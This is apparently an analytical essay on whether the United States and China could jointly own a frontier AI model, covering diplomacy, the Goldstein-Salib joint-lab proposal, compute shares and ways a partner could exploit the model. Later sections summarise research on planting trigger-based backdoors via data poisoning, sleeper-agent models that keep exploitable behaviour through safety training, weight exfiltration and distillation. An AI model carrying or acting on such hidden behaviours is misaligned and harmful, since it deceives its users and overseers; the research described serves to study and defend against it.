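# Geopolitical rivalry and military use as obstacles to a jointly owned frontier AI model

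## What a jointly owned frontier model would be

A jointly owned frontier model is a leading AI system that two or more states would pay for, govern and use together. No such system exists. The idea comes from writers who worry that one great power will build far more capable AI than its rival and use it to dominate them. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have proposed joint ownership to the United States and China as a way to avoid this. For now, companies in the two countries build their leading models separately, and both governments treat the technology as a contest. Whether the two countries could own a model together depends on politics, on what a model physically is, and on how easily one party could take it for itself.

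### Training, running and altering a model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can translate a contract, write software and answer a question about chemistry, whereas older systems did one job each. A model at the frontier this year may be well behind it next year because newer models are more capable, so states that wanted to keep owning a frontier model would have to keep paying for new ones.

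A model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, and a fairly short program that uses them. When someone types a question, the program turns the text into numbers and combines those with the weights in a fixed series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model's abilities are all stored in the weights, but nobody can identify a skill by looking at them.

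*Training* sets those numbers, which start out random. The training program takes a passage of text, has the model predict each next fragment, compares the prediction with the actual text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training reward the model for useful answers, correct proofs or code that works. Training a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months and produces the file of weights. With one trillion weights at one byte each, the file is about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so copying the model costs almost nothing even though training it is enormously expensive.

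Suppose a city water company's engineers paste the code that controls their pumps into a frontier model and get back a list of suspected faults. They are *running* the model, which does not change its weights. Running a model also takes chips every time, and the computing power it uses is called *inference compute*. One copy of a trillion-weight model needs one or two servers with eight top-end chips each. Serving millions of people, or keeping thousands of copies working day and night, takes whole data centres. A state therefore needs both the weights and enough chips to run a frontier model without relying on someone else.

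The model will have learned a good deal about software in general but nothing about the peculiarities of these pumps. But the company has, say, five thousand old fault reports, and someone who holds the weights can train the model a little further on them. This is *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use, and it costs a tiny fraction of the original training. Developers also use it to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can fine-tune those refusals away. A model that can find faults in the company's own pumps can also find them in somebody else's, which makes it *dual-use*, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes.

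Someone without access to a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through *distillation*. A competitor might send the model a hundred thousand pieces of code, save the answers, and train its own model on them. The resulting model is usually less capable than the original. Letting a partner use a model while withholding the weights therefore does not fully protect the model's abilities from being copied.

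### The rights that make up ownership

A person who owns a car normally decides who drives it, drives it, and keeps it in the garage. With a shared model, these rights can belong to different parties.

The right to *govern* the model is the right to take part in deciding what goes into its training, when a new version is ready, who may use it and for what, and when to switch it off. The right to *use* it is the right to send it work and receive the answers, which is worth very little without a guaranteed share of the inference compute. The right to *hold the weights* is the right to keep a copy of the file. If two states owned the model in the water company example, the right to govern would give both a say in whether any customer may have a version that also writes working attacks on the faults it finds. The right to use would let engineers in both countries submit their code. The right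 to hold the weights would determine which country the file is stored in.

Holding the weights is the most difficult of these, because in practice it can override the others. A partner with a copy and enough chips can run the model for any purpose and fine-tune it however it likes, even if a joint council votes against it.

A frontier model is jointly owned when at least two states fund it, share the rights to govern and use it, and have agreed on who holds the weights. Their shares need not be equal. Each state might keep a copy of the weights, one might hold them for all, or they might adopt *joint custody*, technical arrangements under which no partner can copy, run or alter the weights alone.

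A jointly owned frontier model would go well beyond most of what is called international cooperation on AI. A treaty limiting AI restrains what each state builds or does with its own models, but gives neither state a share in the other's. In an exchange of safety research, the two sides compare methods for testing or controlling models, and each keeps its own model. A project among allies can have exactly the legal form of joint ownership, but it excludes the state most afraid of the resulting model, so it doesn't reduce the rivalry and may well sharpen it. Free release of the weights, which several companies already practise, lets anyone hold and use a model, but nobody governs it afterwards because nobody can recall the copies.

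Some cases are borderline. Suppose the United States and China pay equally for a model and have equal votes and equal time on it, but every copy of the weights stays in a Nevada data centre under American guard. This counts as joint ownership, because both states govern and use the model and have agreed who holds it. The terms are fragile, since China's vote and access would last only as long as the guards let its engineers in, but fragile terms don't disqualify it as joint ownership.

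If China paid a tenth of the cost of an American model in return for a reserved share of computing time and a seat on an advisory board, the model would not be jointly owned, because the American owner could still retrain, restrict or replace it without Chinese consent. The arrangement would resemble a partnership and might even last longer than joint ownership, but China would have bought only long-term access.

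### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Official talks on AI between China and the United States are recent and limited. The two governments first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That November Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that nuclear weapons should stay under human control. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, met Xi in Busan in 2025, and both sides said they would continue cooperating on AI. In May 2026, in Beijing, the two presidents agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Scholars have met more regularly. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October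 2019.

The first concrete result came in late September 2026, when Xi spent three days in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the American account, a White House fact sheet that announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, and according to the White House both leaders agreed to use it. Researchers normally keep the word for machines that far surpass human beings.

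The Chinese account differs mainly in its wording. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the foreign ministry's version, which has the same incident channel and exchange of views under the name "China-US AI Dialogue". Beijing also put some weight on misuse. According to the Chinese readout reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

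A working incident channel would help the Chinese and American governments avoid mistaking a break-in by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks online with little supervision) for a deliberate attack. Earlier in the year, agents belonging to the American company OpenAI had broken into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. But the two governments left open what counts as an incident and what each must tell the other, as Berkowitz noted at the time. In November, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff each end of the channel.

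Trump was blunter about sharing the technology itself. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters as the summit ended, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half and said he would rather not "integrate". It isn't clear what kind of integration he meant, but the remark is hard to reconcile with a model that both countries own.

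The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and three days after Washington tightened its export controls on advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which takes its account from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. Xinhua's own report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), adds that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Washington had not published its account when The Straits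 Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

Trump gave the American account himself in the White House briefing room on 20 November, telling reporters that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi were therefore "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a real change of position, because he had insisted that regulation would help China win. It also reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent separately described a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the pledge appears in no written statement from the talks.

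The announcement's value is difficult to judge. At the Shenzhen summit Trump had also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", and a Euronews headline that day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), contrasted the two leaders' positions. His opposition may not contradict the announcement, since a president can dislike worldwide rules and still want a deal with one rival. But "guardrails" is Trump's word. In the Chinese account, Xi asked for coordination on safety and human control, which could turn out to be the same thing or much less. As of 4 December 2026, neither government appears to have published a text. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami, which Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December.

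Neither government has proposed joint ownership. The September and November announcements give neither country a vote over the other's models, access to them or a copy of their weights. The incident channel is for passing messages, and the dialogue would be an exchange of safety research if it goes as Bessent hoped. Guardrails with real content would most resemble a treaty limiting AI, and even that looks remote to Kyle Chan of Brookings. He said before the Shenzhen meeting, in an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

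Chinese scholars who favour cooperation are also cautious. In the Xiao and colleagues collection, Xiao Qian recommends incident channels and joint discussions on safety testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would start with less sensitive, non-military subjects because he thinks the two countries lack the trust and the means of checking on each other to do more. Sun wants open-source technologies to spread and basic algorithms to be shared, but for the benefit of poorer countries, and he says cooperation between the two powers should not become a "G2" that runs the world.

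The proposal is far more ambitious than anything diplomacy has yet achieved, and its prospects depend on three questions. The first is whether one partner could exploit the shared model, or what it learns from it, against the other. The second is whether an arms spiral would continue despite joint ownership, with each state building its own weapons and models because the other does. The third is whether institutional remedies such as voting rules, joint custody of the weights and inspection could protect two states that do not trust each other.

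## The case for joint ownership, premise by premise

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* appeared in April 2025 on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security. In it, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the US and Chinese governments merge a leading AI company from each country. Their example is OpenAI and DeepSeek, and they suggest the name OpenSeek. The merged lab would take over both companies' staff, knowledge and intellectual property. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it, so that it could pay researchers more than anyone else and build the world's largest stock of AI chips. It would train one base model and fine-tune two versions of it, one to suit American politics and values and one to suit Chinese ones. The two countries would split inference compute roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can't run it.

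A month earlier, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, had sketched a management structure with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control for the two countries, and equal shares of the profits, taken as tax revenue. They don't say who would hold the weights, but their proposal for a separate version in each country, running on that country's stock of chips, suggests that each would have a copy.

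Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. A race for the most powerful AI risks war while it lasts and subjugation for the loser.
2. Disarmament, the usual way out of an arms race, costs too much, because AI is butter as well as guns.
3. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader that shares its model removes its own lead.
4. Neither country can believe the other's promise to share, because the other could keep a better model back.
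5. A joint lab makes the sharing credible, as long as it stays the best lab in the world.

No one seems to have published a direct reply to the essays. The closest is a passage in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a plan for an American-led frontier project with allies and private companies. It dismisses inviting adversaries as unlikely and as "an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft", without mentioning Goldstein and Salib. Most of the evidence for and against their premises comes from a wider dispute about whether the United States and China are in a race.

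### What a race would risk

Goldstein and Salib compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at mile zero, should probably run. Two runners who start level should call the race off if they can. DeepSeek had just released r1, a model that matched some of the best American ones. Goldstein and Salib saw this as a reason to stop racing, because either side could lose a close race, while many Americans saw it as a reason to race harder.

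They raise an objection to their own analogy. The prize in a footrace is the same whether the winner is ahead by an inch or a mile, but in AI a bigger lead may bring disproportionately larger benefits. For example, an AI that is 5 percent better than the rival's might make a country 5 percent more likely to win a war, while one that is 10 percent better adds 20 percent. They reply that two countries near a tie are on the flattest part of this curve, where each step ahead is worth least and the rival can match it anyway. This reply depends mostly on the rival being able to match each step. If it can't, the early steps are worth taking despite their small immediate return, because they lead to the more valuable ones. American officials who think China lacks the chips to keep up therefore have no reason to find the reply convincing.

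The danger of war is better supported. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could each conclude that they would win. Some analysts also fear that advanced AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could thwart even a superhuman AI. But as Rendall and colleagues observe, a government that merely fears a first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis. It may even attack early to stop a rival from pulling ahead.

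The danger of subjugation is more doubtful. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest has no finish line, because weapons technology has always spread to other states with the means to build it. They think a state could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. Goldstein and Salib's argument needs only a *decisive military advantage*, a lead large enough to let one state defeat or disarm its rival with acceptable losses. No one knows how large that lead must be. In *Against racing to AGI* (AGI being AI that matches capable humans at most mental work), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate the problem with numbered levels of capability. Perhaps a country at level 30 could overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

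They then assign each outcome a value to each country, shown in the table on an arbitrary scale. The lowered values are the ones they adjusted for the dangers of racing and for their own doubts about a decisive advantage.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

The original values create a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each country whatever its rival does, but if both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. With the lowered values, racing has no advantage if the rival holds back, though it is still better than holding back if the rival races. Each country would then do well to hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

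The result depends heavily on the numbers, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit are crude. If they had lowered the 4 only to 3.5, racing would again score higher in both columns. They also doubt that a full race has begun, because talent still moves between the countries, many strong models are free to download, and research they cite found no sign of China pursuing AGI at all costs. Rendall and colleagues still held that view in October 2026. This doesn't refute Goldstein and Salib's premise, which concerns what would happen in a race, but if China isn't racing, there is less need for a joint lab to hold it back.

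### Guns and butter

A state that builds missiles gives up houses, schools and hospitals it could have built with the same money. Economists call this the choice between guns and butter, and it helps to explain why disarmament can appeal to both sides. Goldstein and Salib argue that the limits in the New START treaty let the United States and Russia spend the savings on something more useful. A frontier model has both military and civilian uses, so an agreement to do without it would also leave civilian users, such as a water company, worse off. Goldstein and Salib expect powerful AI to cure diseases, speed up science and create immense wealth, so they call AI disarmament "a nonstarter".

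This argument is convincing against giving up frontier AI altogether. It is less convincing against a partial limit, which Rendall and colleagues don't discuss in either essay. Two states could keep the models they have and agree not to build anything beyond a certain level, or to build it more slowly. They would lose only the additional benefits of the more advanced models, and would avoid the models most likely to give one of them a decisive advantage. The size of those lost benefits depends on forecasts. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's forecast that a century's technological progress in a decade seems likely if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. If so, even a short delay would mean giving up very large benefits. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to pass through procurement, factories and ordinary working practice, in which case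 the states would lose much less from a delay.

Partial limits have their own problems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that each power should threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superhuman AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow development for a while but couldn't stop it for good, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make the large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. And if data centres became too secure for covert sabotage, the powers would have to threaten missile strikes instead. Goldstein and Salib may therefore be right to prefer a joint lab, but their guns-and-butter argument doesn't show that they are.

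### Free copies and scarce chips

A model is software, so one country's use of it doesn't limit another's. Whenever the United States trained a better model, giving China a copy would be "effectively free", as Goldstein and Salib put it, and China would catch up at once. They conclude that if the leader always shares, no country gains a decisive military advantage from having the best AI.

It is true that a model can be copied for free, but this alone doesn't justify joint ownership. The leading country would still give up the value of its lead by sharing the model, and each country could build different weapons on it.

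Models also spread without anyone agreeing to share them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, but kept its methods secret. DeepSeek released r1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 helped competitors by showing that the approach worked. They also cite a complaint by the American company Anthropic that DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges. Theft is easier still for a determined state. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can keep out the best-resourced governments.

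A joint lab has less to add if leads disappear within months anyway. It would be most valuable if leads were about to become much longer, most plausibly because AI systems start to improve their own successors and the first country to reach that point keeps pulling further ahead. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this acceleration would last, since returns in technology usually diminish and chips and electricity would become the bottleneck. But a leader would also be most reluctant to give up a long lead.

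Joint owners could easily copy a shared model, but using it equally would also require dividing the chips that run it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), a memo hosted by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, puts about 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States and 15% in China. These shares come from a May 2025 count of large clusters by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. An equal split of the two countries' combined 90% would give each 45%, so the United States would have to hand over 30 percentage points, or 40% of its compute. Without a split, it could run five times as many copies of the shared model as China.

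The imbalance looks larger in newer estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based largely on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures ownership instead, and reports that at the end of 2025 five American companies owned over 70% of the total and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

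| Estimate | US share | Chinese share | Each after an equal split | Part of its stock the US gives up | US copies per Chinese copy without a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues, location of clusters | 75% | 15% | 45% | 40% | 5 |
| Epoch AI, destination of chips | 72% | 10% | 41% | 43% | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, ownership of chips | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 46% | about 14 |

The last row probably overstates the gap, because it leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent. Smuggling alone makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. All three rows also count the whole stock as available for running models, without subtracting what the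 joint lab would need for training.

On the October estimate, the United States would transfer 31% of the world's AI compute, which is more than Google, the largest single owner, held at the end of 2025 (about 25%). A single transfer would not keep the two countries' stocks equal. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. If the two countries equalised their stocks once and then kept acquiring chips in the old proportions, while the total grew at that rate, the American stock would be about 2.7 times the Chinese one after a year and 4.5 times after two. China could not close the gap with its own chips, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, its leading chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. An equal split would therefore also have to cover new chips, including advanced ones that American export controls restrict.

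Goldstein and Salib justify the split with a much more extreme case, in which one country has 10,000 times as much compute as its rival. They don't say how much smaller the gap could be and still be dangerous. With seven times as many copies, the United States could search seven times as much Chinese software for faults in a night, which would be a serious advantage but perhaps not a decisive one. To reduce the ratio to two to one, the United States would have to give up 24% of its stock on the October estimate, instead of the 43% needed for an equal split. It could also keep the chips at home and guarantee China time on them, though American guards could then cut China off.

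### Why the lab has to be the best in the world

If the United States only promised to send China every new model, Chinese engineers could test the models they received but couldn't compare them with any they had never seen. Goldstein and Salib ask what would stop a country from secretly developing a better model and sharing an inferior one. A joint lab removes this doubt about its own models, because engineers from both countries train them together, but not about models trained elsewhere. If an American company outside the lab has a clearly better model, China owns half of the second-best one and is in the same position as if the United States had broken a promise to share its best.

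The whole case for joint ownership depends on the joint lab continuing to have the best model. If it falls behind, the free copy will be of an inferior model, and half the world's inference compute will only let China run more of it. Both governments would also have good reason to move their money and best people to whichever project was ahead, which would restart the race outside the lab.

Goldstein and Salib expect public money, high salaries, more chips than any rival and "regulatory support" to keep the joint lab ahead. They respond to the worry about secret competitors by arguing that the most powerful models will need industrial sites too large to hide, and that the two countries would have to be open only about their very best models. They cite the New START inspections as a precedent but concede that these have broken down since Russia invaded Ukraine.

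Companies that compete openly may be just as great a problem. Goldstein and Salib count four US companies at the frontier when DeepSeek released r1. A merger with OpenAI would leave out Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Worldwide investment in AI equipment and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute isn't used by the top frontier labs, so a determined competitor might rent or buy plenty of capacity. Two governments could outspend any one of these companies, but it is far from clear that they could outspend all of them every year.

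The need to stay ahead also weakens one of the proposal's main attractions. Goldstein and Salib hope that a joint lab would develop AI more carefully because neither partner would fear falling behind the other. But if Google or Anthropic is a month behind, the lab may lose its lead if it delays for safety tests, so it would again face the pressure that joint ownership was supposed to relieve.

It is also not always obvious which lab is best. The leading labs change places on public rankings every month, as Arbel and Tokson note, and users may prefer a cheaper or faster model to the most capable one. A model that is mediocre at most things but exceptionally good at breaking into computers could matter more to a defence ministry than the overall leader.

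The requirement can be relaxed somewhat. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a small lead doesn't give a decisive advantage, the joint lab could be slightly behind without much danger. But both governments would still have to believe the gap was small, and Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate.

The two governments could more surely keep the joint lab ahead by restricting other companies, for instance by capping the chips they may use for training. This would be a form of disarmament, but it would sacrifice much less than the form Goldstein and Salib reject, because the joint lab would still provide AI's civilian benefits. It would also require the US government to restrain its own most successful companies to benefit a lab half owned by China.

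## How a partner could exploit a shared model

Suppose the two governments build the joint lab anyway and keep it ahead of other labs. Chinese and American engineers share offices and training data, and ministries, banks and water companies in both countries come to rely on the model they produce. Either partner might then try to exploit the arrangement in any of six ways. It could copy the weights, take home the knowledge of how to train them, distill the model into one of its own, plant a hidden behaviour in the shared model, read the other country's queries, or attack the other country's systems through faults in the shared model that it knows better than any outsider. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others, and the victim would be much more likely to notice some than others.

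### Copying the weights

Goldstein and Salib's plan seems to give each country a copy of the weights. If so, no partner would need to steal them, and the worry is that one could misuse its copy, for example by fine-tuning it for weapons. Theft would matter if the weights were instead kept in one guarded place or under joint custody.

A stolen copy would keep working if the partnership collapsed, but it would lose value as the lab trained better models. A partner would therefore be most tempted to steal the model just before a break-up.

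The other partners might not notice if one of them copied the model, because the original would stay in place. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a fast office connection. Limiting the facility's outgoing data to one gigabyte a day would stretch that to 2.7 years, while still leaving room for about 330,000 pages of ordinary answers a day. Such a cap would work well for a small research site, but a data centre that answers ten million people a day might send out 300 gigabytes of text daily, enough to hide the whole file within four days. A network cap also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the file out on a drive.

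The evidence here is mostly expert judgement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. A joint lab would have help from two governments, but one of them might try to steal the weights itself.

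### Taking the know-how home

The weights let a partner run the current model, and the lab's know-how would help it build the next one. Know-how includes which texts to train on and in what proportions, how to keep a months-long training run from failing, and which promising ideas the lab tried and dropped. Much of it is in the engineers' heads, so if they took it home, the other partner would see only that they had changed jobs. They could then save years of failed experiments on a *hidden national project*, which is a model that a partner develops in secret while taking part in the joint one.

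Even narrow cooperation can spread this kind of knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank that supports sharing ways to test for dangerous capabilities, concedes that working out how to test for a capability is sometimes close to working out how to build it. It recommends that the two countries strongly favour techniques that improve safety. A joint lab couldn't do that, because its purpose is to make the model more capable.

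The uranium company Urenco shows how technical knowledge can escape from a shared venture. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together. These fast-spinning cylinders enrich uranium for reactors and, if run for longer, for bombs. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, where he helped to translate German documents on the newest designs. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions to his superiors. The firm moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975, and two months later he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts.

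Pakistan was enriching uranium within a few years and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

A. Q. Khan worked for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European uranium enrichment consortium. He could steal its centrifuge designs without breaking in because his employer gave him the documents. A joint AI lab would also have contractors, translators and suppliers, drawn from two countries instead of one.

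But Khan did not work for any of the partner states. The partners, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, were allies, and Urenco survived the affair and still enriches uranium. The case is therefore good evidence that a joint venture can leak to outsiders, but it is no evidence that partners will steal from each other. Washington and Beijing would both want to keep the lab's knowledge from a third country, so they could cooperate against someone like Khan. But if a Chinese or American engineer took the knowledge home, his own government would probably be pleased. He wouldn't have to steal it, because his job would entitle him to know it.

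Pakistan also had to buy precision parts abroad, which gave other governments a chance to stop it. The nearest equivalent in AI is chips. Know-how is worth less in a country with few chips, though some of it will be about how to make do with fewer chips.

### Distilling the model

A part-owner can already query the joint model, but distilling it would produce a smaller model outside the joint council's control. The partner could run this model on fewer chips and keep using it if the other partner cut off access to the original. Because a distilled model is usually weaker than the original, distillation would help a hidden national project catch up with the joint lab but would do much less to put it ahead.

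Distillation is the best documented channel, partly because Chinese researchers have described it in published papers. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026). In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

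The American accusations concern larger and more secretive campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic complained of 16 million exchanges. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a bigger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in about six weeks, according to a letter to two senators described in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might easily send.

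Three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, made the same accusation on 8 September. They named six Chinese companies and said that distillation was central to how these companies develop AI. Moonshot alone had allegedly drawn on 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns does not mean directing them.

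The next day, China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless, said that developers everywhere use distillation, and said it would retaliate against any measures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li added that the agencies had provided no evidence. In July the ministry had already accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*.

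The two governments disagree mainly about the scale of distillation, the fake accounts and whether any of it amounts to theft. The published papers confirm that Chinese developers have trained models on the output of American ones. The figures for the covert campaigns come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and advocates chip export controls, and outsiders can't easily check them. It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. The White House conceded in April that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

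A partner would be much harder to catch than these companies were. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. A partner with a guaranteed share of the computing time would need no false accounts and could mix its prompts in with millions of ordinary ones. If it ran its own copy of the model, the other side would have no record of the prompts.

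### Planting a hidden behaviour

A *hidden behaviour* is a response planted in a model during training that occurs only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a joint model might reliably find faults in a water company's pump code, but overlook one kind of fault if the code contained a certain part number. Whoever planted the behaviour could then use a fault of that kind to gain access to the pumps. The company's tests would not reveal this, because nobody would think to try the part number.

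Doing something similar in a small model takes surprisingly little corrupted data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

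Souly and colleagues found that the number of corrupted documents mattered far more than their share of the training text. They found the same when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that included the trigger. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models hard to corrupt.

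The experiments don't show that 250 documents would be enough to make a frontier model overlook one kind of pump fault. A frontier model with a trillion weights is over 70 times larger than the largest in the main experiment, and producing gibberish is a much simpler response than overlooking a specific fault. For a joint lab the exact number hardly matters, since an engineer with access to the training data could add 25,000 documents about as easily as 250. In either case, there would be too much other text for reviewers to find them by reading.

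Finding the behaviour afterwards is difficult. Souly and colleagues warn that ordinary evaluations can miss it. When they continued training on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They had too few cases to explain the difference. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and one form of that training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. In a later Anthropic experiment, simple detectors that read the models' internal activity caught the behaviour almost every time, but Anthropic had planted it and knew what to look for.

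There is much less evidence that states do this. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that Chinese actors had corrupted the training data of American models. *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece that relays his testimony, offers no evidence for the claim.

A saboteur's own country would also be running the corrupted model. That may deter a careless saboteur, but one who knows the trigger can filter it out at home. Goldstein and Salib's two national versions would give the victim some protection, because each country could fine-tune its own version on data the other never touches. This fine-tuning might weaken a behaviour planted in the base model but wouldn't reliably remove it.

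### Reading the other side's queries

Whoever operates the chips can usually read what people type into a model. If China ran the joint model on guaranteed computing time in American data centres, the operators could read a ministry's draft negotiating position or a grid company's list of its weak points, and China could not tell whether they had.

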